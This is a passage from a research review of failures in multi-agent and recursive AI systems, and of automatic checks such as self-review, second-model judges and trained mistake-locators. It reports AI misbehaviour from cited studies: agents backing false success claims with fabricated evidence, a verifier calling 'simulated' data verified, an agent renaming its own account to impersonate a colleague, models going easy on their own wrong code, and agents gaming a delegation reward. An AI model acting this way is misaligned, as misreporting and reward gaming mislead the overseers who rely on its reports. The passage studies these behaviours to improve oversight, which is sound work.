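In 68 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the symptom appeared. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the mistake entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs and left it unused in 60 (88%). In 41 of those 60, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

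An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). In 14 others, an agent expressed doubt, for example by asking someone to verify a result, but nobody followed up. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong belief or other faulty state, but none removed all of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a record of progress, which often revealed that the agents were stuck in a loop. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the same underlying assumption, so the agents ended up in another loop.

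The sample included only failed runs, which helps explain why it contains no successful repairs. An agent that notices and corrects a wrong belief is more likely to succeed, and its run would then have been left out. The figures therefore can't show how often agents repair their mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the 610 successful coding runs had recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents reacted to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Successful recoveries were also quicker, taking a median of 5 steps compared with 12 for failed attempts. These are correlations, and harder tasks may produce signals that are harder to interpret, but they suggest that a signal is of little use to an overseer unless someone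 also checks that the agent has changed its approach in response.

An agent's own account of the outcome can't replace that check. In 26% of the failed coding runs, the agent backed a claim of success with fabricated evidence. Most of these fabrications began at or after the point of no recovery. Someone who reads only the last message from such a leaf may be more reassured than if they had read an honest message from an earlier step.

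### What could have reached the mistake?

For each failed run, Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which kinds of control could have detected the mistake and acted on it. Several could qualify in the same run, but only one counted as the most direct.

| Control | How it works | Could have reached the mistake | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | A separate model reads the output or the trace, including evidence the worker did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
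| Task contract | The goal, limits and criteria for success are fixed before work begins | 67% | 17 runs |
| Re-checked beliefs | An agent checks a belief against its environment before relying on it | 43% | 17 runs |
| Stall rule | The system stops or escalates a run that makes no progress | 40% | 14 runs |
| Provenance | Every stored fact carries its source | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | A person reads the proposed effects and evidence, with power to veto | 33% | 0 runs |
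| Runtime policy | Fixed rules apply to each tool call | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | A program checks the result against a requirement | 21% | 8 runs |
| Coordination protocol | Enforced rules govern messages and ownership | 19% | 4 runs |
| Information-flow separation | Untrusted data cannot direct what an agent does | 4% | 1 run |
| Checkpoint | The system restores an earlier state | 1% | 0 runs |

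These percentages measure how often a judge "reaches" a mistake, meaning that the relevant evidence is within its view, not how often it would catch the mistake. A judge may still overlook that evidence, as the working agents did in 41 runs, and one built on the same model might well overlook the same things. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any task with a control in place, so it is unknown how many failures each control would have prevented.

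The controls also suit different mistakes. Provenance was most often the most direct control, mainly because of the fabrications. If the system refuses to store a fact without a source, an agent can't pass off an invented maintenance cost as something it looked up. A task contract would help more when a manager gives its team the wrong question. Restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, but a checkpoint can't detect a mistake, which may be why it scores only 1%. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task statement or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

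The poor result for human review is a weak reason to rule people out. No people took part in these runs, so the 33% is an AI model's opinion about a hypothetical reviewer. The definitions may also have lowered the figure. Wang and colleagues define human review as protecting approvals and policies, but three quarters of the mistakes first affected plans, facts and beliefs. The table assigns reading the trace for contradictions to an independent judge, although a person could also do it. A person might not do it well, since Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects.

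The study has other limits. Its annotator was an AI model, Claude, and no human has yet labelled a sample of the same runs. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the records. According to the study, human checking could change some of the labels for the kind of origin, which were the hardest to assign. The runs were not chosen at random, although the Who&When part resembles the full collection in length. The agents are old by current standards, and the CaptainAgent teams ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of some kinds, which would change the mixture. The tasks were mostly questions and programming in closed environments, so the runs contain almost no evidence about side effects.

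In another trace that Wang and colleagues discuss, from a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was located. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", then sent its question to a different colleague and reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have cleared its false belief but left the account with the wrong name. To prevent the name change, a person or a rule would have had to block it beforehand.

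### Is the planner or the executor to blame?

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. They gave web agents good plans, based on key steps that experts had identified for 104 tasks on live websites. An AI model turned these steps into short plans, averaging three subgoals, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand.

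With GPT-5 nano as the executor, agents completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of the plans, and an AI judge counted 36.4% of the tasks as successful. Two other small models succeeded on 29.2% and 17.3% of tasks. An executor that completed each part of a three-part plan 73% of the time would complete the whole plan about 39% of the time (0.73³ ≈ 0.39), close to GPT-5 nano's rate. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and a third of the web addresses it tried to open directly did not work.

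By contrast, *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes most failures to the orchestrator. The researchers ran four systems, which wrote research reports, produced code, browsed the web or answered questions from stored documents. GPT-4o was the orchestrator, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o as executors. People then classified the failures, attributing errors in planning or assignment to the orchestrator and errors in using tools to the executors. The orchestrator accounted for 67.7% of failures on average and for the majority in every system. The executors' share was largest in the web browsing system, at 36.2%.

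The studies measured different things. Aghzal and colleagues held the plan fixed and measured how often execution still failed, while Zhu and colleagues let both planning and execution vary and then assigned blame for the failures. Both results could come from the same system. Suppose a planner gets 60 of 100 plans wrong, all 60 of those tasks fail, and executors fail on 60% of tasks even when the plan is right. Then 24 of the 40 tasks with good plans also fail. If labellers blame the first mistake, they attribute 60 of the 84 failures, or 71%, to the planner. But if a person corrected every plan, 60 of the 100 tasks would still fail. A large share of the blame shows where failures often start, but it may be a poor guide to how many of them a correction there would prevent.

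Studies also draw the line between planning and execution in different places. Zhu and colleagues' orchestrator assigns work throughout the run, and their examples of its failures include losing track of the task and repeating steps. In the web study, the human-written plan replaced only the initial list of subgoals, so repeated actions within a subgoal counted as poor execution. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) classifies plans that look plausible but exceed the executor's abilities as planning failures, although the first visible problem would be an executor that can't finish its subtask.

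The same difficulty affects a person who reviews plans, because a plan can match what an expert would write and still not suit the agent that has to carry it out. Aghzal and colleagues let agents revise their own plans after one attempt at a task. Agents completed more of the subgoals in the revised plans, even though these plans resembled the human-written ones less closely.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share. An orchestrator can often compensate for an executor's mistake by assigning the work again, but this gives it more to keep track of. If it then loses its way, the failure may count against the orchestrator even though the trouble began below it. One of their experiments supports this explanation. They measured how uncertain an orchestrator was about which of seven executors to use next, using the entropy

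H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of choosing executor i. H is zero when the choice is certain and about 2.8 when all seven are equally likely. They fitted a curve to the way this uncertainty changed during a run. When they replaced the executors' outputs with correct ones, the size of the curve's initial swing fell from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the orchestrator's uncertainty therefore came from what the executors had sent it, though uncertainty about whom to ask is not the same as failure.

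Some of the disagreement is real, however. One of Zhu and colleagues' four systems was modelled on Magentic-One, and there too the orchestrator got most of the blame. In Who&When, human annotators most often blamed the web surfer for failures in Magentic-One itself. The two studies used only partly overlapping tasks and different rules for assigning blame.

Wang and colleagues found another problem with the Who&When labels. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter at the model's provider ended the run by blocking a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the label assigns the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web surfer. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but correcting it would not necessarily have stopped the filter from ending the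 run. This finding came from a text search of the original logs and did not depend on Claude's judgement.

Neither study combined good and bad plans with strong and weak executors on the same tasks, as researchers would have to do to separate the two sources of failure. The distinction matters to the council because it affects whether to correct the plan before the agents start or check the leaf agents while they work. The web study suggests that with weak executors, correcting the plan would leave most of the failures in place.

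## Does deeper or wider delegation cause more failures?

A task tree can grow wider, with more agents working side by side under one planner, or deeper, with agents splitting their subtasks again. The product formula predicts more failures either way, because both add nodes. But in experiments, teams of agents nearly doubled the success rate on one kind of task and cut it by more than two thirds on another. The results on depth conflict.

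### More agents side by side

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested width in 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and five architectures:

- Single: one agent does all the work.
- Independent: three agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
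- Centralized: an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their results before combining them.
- Decentralized: three agents debate over several rounds until they settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

Every architecture had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so each member of a team had fewer steps available than an agent working alone. No team split a task more than once.

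| Benchmark | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% if centralized, +2% if independent |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting game | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Centralized teams had the best result, raising the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. Independent teams had the worst, with the success rate in the crafting game falling to 17.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

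The financial questions divide into independent parts. One agent can read regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In the crafting game, each move depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used up budget the agents needed for thinking.

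Difficulty does not explain the contrast, since single agents failed more often on the financial questions than in the game. Kim and colleagues also give the two benchmarks nearly equal complexity scores (0.407 and 0.419), though this is weak evidence because they based the scores partly on how much teams hurt performance. Sequential dependence also fits the game's much larger loss better than a more serious rival explanation, that teams have less room to help where a single agent already does well. The rival explanation is supported by the study's most robust finding, that adding agents brings diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The crafting game is above that threshold and financial analysis is below it. But office tasks and software repair are also above it, and even the worst teams lost only 11% and 15% on them.

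By this reasoning, the council can safely give cost, service and emissions to separate agents as long as each can finish without the others. The maintenance estimate is riskier to delegate separately because it depends on the breakdown figures.

In a side experiment on web research, a weak orchestrator with strong executors did better than a strong orchestrator with weak executors in all three model families. The differences were only two to five percentage points, too small to settle whether the orchestrator or the executors limit a system's performance.

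### What "17-fold error amplification" means

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. These numbers can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average and no team could fail 17 times as often. The paper's description of mistakes that "cascade to the final output" makes them easy to misread that way.

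The figures are estimates, based on the text in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The study separately measures the ratio of failure rates, which is what Banu means by error amplification, at about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams, for instance, failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times as often as single agents.

The larger amplification figures did not significantly predict performance in a regression that controlled for other factors (p = 0.658). They were associated with lower success on tasks that single agents already handled well (p = 0.022), but this association was not significant after correction for testing 19 predictors. The test was weak because the researchers used a single amplification value for each architecture across all benchmarks, which gave the regression only five values.

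The study therefore doesn't show that a central reviewer cuts failures to a quarter. Centralized teams succeeded on 46.3% of tasks, about the same as single agents (46.6%) and well above independent teams (37.0%). They also took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so someone reviewing the full log would have almost four times as many turns to read for about the same success rate.

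### How a model calls itself

None of those teams was recursive. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a simple form of recursion for inputs that are too long for a model to read at once. A program stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only how long the input is, how it begins and how to get at the rest. The model then works in a loop:

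1. It writes code that looks at parts of the input or cuts it into pieces.
2. The code can call a model on each piece and store the answers in variables.
3. The model sees a short extract of whatever the code prints, and decides what to do next.
4. The loop ends when the code stores a final answer.

The root could split ten years of bus repair records into months, have a fresh copy of the model label each breakdown, and count the labels in Python. A few lines of code can start thousands of these model calls. This may help an overseer, who could review the code and the one question used for every piece instead of thousands of separate handoffs.

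A depth limit of 0 rules out calls to other models. With a limit of 1, the called models simply answer. With a limit of 2, they get Python sessions of their own and can make further calls. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested four limits with GPT-5 at the root and the smaller GPT-5 mini below it:

| Depth limit | Labelling and counting entries | Comparing pairs of entries | Questions about code |
|---|---|---|---|
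| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 24.0 |
| 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 58.0 |

Greater depth helped most with comparing pairs, where the work grows with the square of the number of entries, but that test had only 20 questions. For labelling and counting, nearly all the benefit came from the first level of calls. On questions about code, a third level undid the gains of the first two.

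### Where recursion did harm

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of this work with two open models and found that a second level of recursion lowered accuracy in three of four comparisons. On the labelling and counting test, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 42.1% with a depth limit of 1 and 33.7% with a limit of 2. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% without recursion, 60.0% with a limit of 1 and 55.0% with a limit of 2. On the other test, finding a phrase hidden in a long text, both models always succeeded without recursion. DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 85% with a limit of 1 and 70% with a limit of 2, while its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 and then 345. Kimi scored 90% with either limit.

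Wang describes three types of failure. In the first, the model answered from its training instead of the text. When asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, DeepSeek listed those of nuclear physics. In the second, Kimi returned a line of code that would have printed the answer. In the third, DeepSeek spent more than twelve minutes on a simple comparison, then submitted pages of working instead of the short answer requested. A person would notice the second and third at once, but the first is more dangerous because the answer looks complete and a reader without the source text has no reason to doubt it.

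Each condition had a single run of 20 tasks, so Kimi's drop from 60% to 55% is a difference of one task. The result is a warning about two models not specially trained in recursion, and it can't establish a general rule about depth.

Dividing the input can also fail at the first level. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj et al., 2026) tested whether models could apply written rules to particular cases. GPT-5.1 calculated airline baggage fees correctly in 86.3% of cases when its prompt contained the whole policy, but in only 12.5% in a recursive setup that allowed up to 50 calls to copies of itself. Accuracy on tax calculations fell from 54.3% to 11.4%. The score on yes-or-no questions about tax law fell only slightly, from 0.700 to 0.683.

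GPT-5.1 scored 88.9% on baggage fees and 69.2% on taxes when it could search the rules as a file without recursion, so moving the rules out of the prompt was not the problem. Dou and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they note that statutes often put definitions and exceptions far from the rules they qualify. A copy that sees only one extract may apply a rule correctly but miss its exception. The study tried only one recursive setup and turned off GPT-5.1's extended reasoning, so a different setup might lose much less accuracy.

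### What depth can do in principle

The strongest theoretical case for depth is a proof by Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, that a system with a fixed depth limit can solve no more than a single agent that keeps condensing its own notes. When an agent calls a child, the system stores the agent's context until the child returns. With a depth limit of D, at most D + 1 contexts exist at once. If each agent can hold at most S tokens, these contexts together hold at most (D + 1)S tokens. Because D is fixed, this is only a constant multiple of what one agent can hold.

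If the depth can grow with the problem, the pile of waiting contexts can become exponentially larger than S. The system can then solve any problem that takes up to exponentially many steps in S. Most complexity theorists believe this is a strictly larger class of problems.

In a board game, for example, an agent can find out whether a position is winning by asking other agents about each position it could move to, and those agents do the same. Each agent needs to keep track of only its own board, although the chain of waiting agents may be as long as the game.

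The proof shows what is possible for a model that follows the procedure without error. The procedure may require exponential depth and even longer running times, and the proof assumes that S is large enough to hold the whole input. So the proof does not imply that a second level will help today's models with long documents.

It also seems to conflict with *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026), which says depth 1 is as expressive as greater depth. The two claims probably rest on different assumptions about memory. A recursive language model can keep any amount of data in its Python variables, whereas the proof counts an agent's working storage towards S.

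Yang and colleagues trained small models to evaluate positions in Go on a 4×4 board. The recursive model reproduced the full search correctly for 91.8% of positions like those in training, compared with 73.4% for a model that wrote everything in one sequence. When the searches were longer than any in training, the recursive model still did much better, but its accuracy fell to 38.5%, while the other model's fell to 1.0%.

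The same experiment gives a reason not to judge a tree by its final answer alone. On positions like those in training, the single-sequence model gave the right winner in 96.9% of runs, but gave both the right winner and a valid proof in only 81.6%. For the recursive model, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%.

### Training agents to delegate

Models that have never practised delegation may use it badly, which could explain some of the failures above. *Recursive Agent Optimization* trains one model to play every role in the tree, from root to leaf. Gandhi and colleagues reward each agent with

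R = s + λ × (average s of its children),

where s measures success on a task from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much delegation counts. With λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its task and has three of its four children succeed receives 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. The average is there for a reason. When the researchers rewarded the number of successful children instead, agents learned to start large numbers of easy, unnecessary subtasks, and their success rate eventually collapsed.

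The trained agents beat single agents that had also had training on the same tasks:

| Task | Single agent | Recursive agents | Depth that recursive agents used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game, hard items | 20% | 88% | Up to 10 |
| Questions on long transcripts (average score) | 0.203 | 0.320 | Nearly always 1 |
| Chained web research | 24% | 40% | Average of 4 on tasks that only they solved |

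The crafting game is the best evidence that the gains hold at greater depth. Agents trained only on medium-difficulty items, with a depth limit of 6, used more than 6 levels on hard ones. But the game suits recursion unusually well, because making an ingredient is a smaller version of the same task and the game can check exactly whether an agent has made it. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that real work often requires subtasks of quite different kinds, such as searching, writing and checking.

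In web research, where the depth limit was 4, the recursive agents typically reached that limit on the tasks that only they solved. On questions that both systems answered, the recursive agents took 121 steps to the single agent's 5, and about 18 times as long. The study did not run the same trained agents under a range of depth limits, so its results can't separate the benefit of depth from the benefit of extra computation.

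Training can also help with width. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a model on short inputs with a depth limit of 1, then tested it on inputs 2 to 64 times longer. Its scores stayed close to those on the short inputs. It had learned a way of dividing the work that it could repeat over more pieces, each no harder than before.

Task length also affects whether splitting a task helps. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare the accuracy an agent loses as its context fills up with the accuracy lost in a handoff. They measured the two losses separately on a bookkeeping task and predicted that splitting would start to help at a task depth of 10. Splitting did do better at depths of 20, 50 and 100. These figures are for the depth of the task, not of the delegation tree, but they show why splitting can lower accuracy on a short task and raise it on a long one.

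### What depth does to oversight

Even where depth improves results, it changes what a person can oversee. Suppose the bus report needs 27 leaves. One planner could create all of them, or agents could split the work into three parts, three times over:

| | One split into 27 | Three rounds of splitting into 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to review | 1 | 13 |
| Handoffs, down and up | 54 | 78 |
| Plans between the council and a leaf's actions | 1 | 3 |
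| Results that each merge combines | 27 | 3 |

In the wide tree, a council officer who approves the first plan has seen every leaf's assignment, but in the deep tree 12 more plans follow. Each merge is easier to check in the deep tree, though, because a person has to compare only three results at a time.

With each extra level, another agent also rewords the task. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied cases in which one agent had correctly identified a condition that had to be met before anyone acted. When the handoff shortened this finding or merged it into a plan, the next agent often received the condition as a caveat it could note and ignore. The final result could still look successful. In the bus report, "do not contact transit operators without permission" might become "the council prefers to be consulted". If each handoff preserved the rule 95%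 of the time, the rule would reach a given leaf intact 95% of the time in the wide tree and 86% in the deep one.

Much of this loss comes from writing each summary from the previous one. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains in which each agent instead wrote its summary from the full record, under the same 300-character limit. For the two strongest models, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the settings where the loss was greatest.

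A system can also pass the original task statement to every agent, as Yang and colleagues did when they trained a model to solve logic puzzles. Every leaf agent working on the bus report would then receive the council's rule in its original words, along with any instructions added by the agents above it, which the council would still not have approved.

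## Which automatic checks catch mistakes, and which miss them?

A large task tree produces more work than a person can read, so developers usually try automatic checks first. An agent or a second model can review the work, a program can run tests that the agent never sees, and in mathematics a proof checker can verify every step. Each of these checks has less in common with the worker than the one before. An agent that misunderstood a task will probably misunderstand it again while reviewing the result, whereas a proof checker applies the same rules of logic to any proof. But a check that is independent of the worker can still be inaccurate, and some model reviewers do little better than chance.

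### Twenty requests in a row

The most detailed evidence comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 coding requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A model wrote each request from tests the developers had added at that point in the project's history, and the agent cannot see these tests. The researchers kept a chain only if the developers' code passed every test, so a failure is unlikely to come from a faulty test.

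An agent receives each request in a fresh conversation, edits and tests the code, and submits it when it considers the work done. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, but the agent never sees the results. The next request starts from the code the agent left, so if the last submission failed the hidden tests for its own request, the agent unknowingly builds on faulty code.

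Ten models made eight attempts at every chain. On average, they completed 95% of requests when given each one separately, but in the chains their final code passed every hidden test in only 51% of attempts, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Only 39% of attempts reached the end without a miss or a broken test along the way, close to the product formula's prediction for 20 requests at 95% each (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The final pass rate is higher because agents sometimes repaired earlier failures.

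The agents' code was not a bad foundation in itself. When all the earlier work had passed its tests, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers', with a difference of less than four points for every model. After a silent miss, they failed the next request about twice as often, even counting only that request's own tests. Part of the increase arose because hard requests tend to follow one another. But when agents attempted the same requests on the developers' code, they still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. The damage also grew as failures accumulated:

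| Earlier requests still failing | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| 1 | 93.6% | 89.4% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 78.3% | 81.4% |
| 3 or more | 78.1% | 69.1% | 69.9% |

*Success rate on the next request*

These are chains of requests rather than trees. Every request in a chain starts from all the code before it, while a mistake in the bus report's emissions branch may never affect the cost branch. The results apply most directly where one node depends on another's output, as the maintenance estimate depends on the breakdown figures. Even in BOBA-Bench, only 29% of requests used a function, class or module introduced by the request just before. A mistake that the checks miss could therefore do more harm than in these chains if every subtask in a tree depends on the previous result, and almost none if the branches are separate.

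### Agents reviewing their own work

The agents in BOBA-Bench wrote and ran their own tests before submitting, but passing these tests barely lowered the chance of a miss. An agent that misreads a request can build the same misreading into both the code and the tests. Correct code can also fail an agent's tests. When four models wrote tests from the request alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the test suites.

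Asking for a review after the work is finished doesn't solve the problem. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, without revealing who had written them. The models judged 53% correctly. Some accepted their own wrong code more often than other models' wrong code. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own, compared with 37% to 52% of the others'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference between their own wrong code and the others'.

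*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports the same tendency in questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers in a fresh context, with the author's identity hidden. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the study adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing its mistakes were. So a developer can't make self-review independent just by opening a new conversation. In a recursive system where one model plays every role, a parent that checks its child's work is reviewing the same model's work. It may also overlook evidence that is plainly in view, as agents did in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced.

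### A second model

A different model avoids this leniency towards its own work, but it still has to recognise a mistake. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench mostly erred in one direction or the other:

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

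GPT-6 Astra rejected most code, but it accepted about 40% of the wrong code and 42% of the correct code, so its approval was almost no evidence that code was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but even its rates would produce mostly false alarms in a tree where most nodes are right. If it reviewed all 1,300 nodes in 100 bus reports at these rates, and 3% of the nodes were wrong, it would catch 9 of the 39 mistakes and reject 98 correct results. Only about one alarm in twelve would be real. The rates were measured on code and might differ for bus reports, but any reviewer of mostly correct work faces this problem.

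More mistakes also get past the checker when its errors are correlated with the worker's. Suppose that, out of 1,000 false statements about buses, the worker would accept 100 as true and the checker would accept 50. If their errors are unrelated, both would accept the same 5 or so. If the worker accepts every false statement that the checker accepts, the overlap rises to 50, ten times as many, although neither model has become less accurate. With a correlation of 0.25, the overlap is about 21.

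*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of 15 open models. The models judged fixed claims, and the researchers expect that errors may be more closely correlated when models judge each other's work.

A common remedy is choosing a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest came from each model's error rate, so a more accurate checker may help more than one from another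 family.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, however, that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Even a different kind of judge may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the study counted disagreement with human raters as a mistake, and the raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

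Other evidence suggests that models often make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the error sets of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The models differed in how strictly they read the criteria. The small overlap is a good reason to try a second reviewer, but it doesn't show that the errors are independent. If two models each err on a fifth of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of cases and at least one will be wrong on 36%, an overlap of about 11%.

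Adding judges can even make results worse. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote is more likely than a single judge to accept such answers, just as voting among agents reinforces a wrong answer that most of them prefer. Suppose that half of all answers are right, and that one judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones. If a majority of several judges accepts 99% and 33%, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 79% to 75%. Iyengar proves that, given enough candidate answers to choose from, adding judges makes results worse whenever voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

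Gorbett and colleagues offer a simple way to detect some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. A developer asks both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "electric buses cost less to maintain than diesel buses" and "electric buses do not cost less to maintain than diesel buses". Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because this looks the same as agreeing on the truth. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset.

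### Training a checker to find mistakes

A reviewer is more useful if it can identify where the work went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 single-agent runs covering software repair, terminal tasks and biological data analysis. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a checker that read only that step would have found nothing wrong.

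The researchers then asked six leading models to find the first mistake. The best score was 27% on software runs and 32% on terminal runs. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake as correct raised the best scores to 49% and 54%. Such an answer could still save a person time, since reading the named step and the three on either side is much quicker than reading a run of thirty or more. The best model found 63% of first mistakes in the science runs, which averaged only ten steps.

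Models were better at telling whether a run contained a mistake at all, but here too they either flagged many correct runs or missed many failed ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed software runs, but its figures imply that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the failed runs and about 17% of the correct ones.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on the human labels to see whether it could learn the skill. The main part of its reward multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout left alone by the share of wrong steps that it caught. When most steps are correct, training can favor a model that approves everything. Multiplying the two shares gives that strategy a score of zero, whereas averaging them would have given it half the maximum.

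Scout located mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. Using it to pick the best of several attempts at the same task also raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair. On the science tasks, which were not part of its training, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. There were only 89 terminal tasks, so the gain there amounts to seven or eight tasks.

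When a checker chooses among an agent's attempts, adding more attempts doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Suppose that an agent is right 30% of the time, and that a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The checker then accepts 41% of the agent's answers, made up of 27% that are right and 14% that are wrong. An accepted answer chosen at random is therefore right 66% of the time, whether the agent makes ten attempts or a thousand. More attempts only make it more likely that the checker will accept at least one answer. To get above 66%, a developer needs a better agent, a better checker, or scores that identify the most reliable answers.

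SERA (self-evaluating recursive agents), a method from Lyu and colleagues, applies this kind of selection to every node in a tree. After a child has run, a separate call to the same model scores its work against weighted criteria that the parent wrote beforehand. For the maintenance leaf, the criteria might be a source for every figure (weight 0.5), figures from the same year (0.3) and a cost per kilometre (0.2). If the work fully meets the first and third criteria and half meets the second, it scores 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85. A child that didn't complete the task scores zero.

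This is self-review, but Lyu and colleagues use outside verdicts to train the model to write better criteria. The system runs several attempts at the same subtask, and a program or an external model marks which succeeded. Training rewards criteria that give successful attempts higher scores than failed ones. On a text game that requires agents to coordinate, this training raised the success rate from 51% to 60%, and the full method reached 65%. In a crafting game, when the researchers also rewarded criteria for spreading the scores apart, whether or not better work scored higher, success fell from 75% to 66%.

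After training, the system could run two attempts at each node and keep the one with the higher score. This raised the success rate in the text game from 65.1% to 67.5%. Having an external model apply the criteria produced about the same gain. The evidence for the gain is weak because it is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs without selection (3.5 points). Selection did not improve an untrained model's results. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model on two artificial games, and they warn that a model that writes and applies its own criteria could learn to inflate its scores.

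### What one message from outside can do

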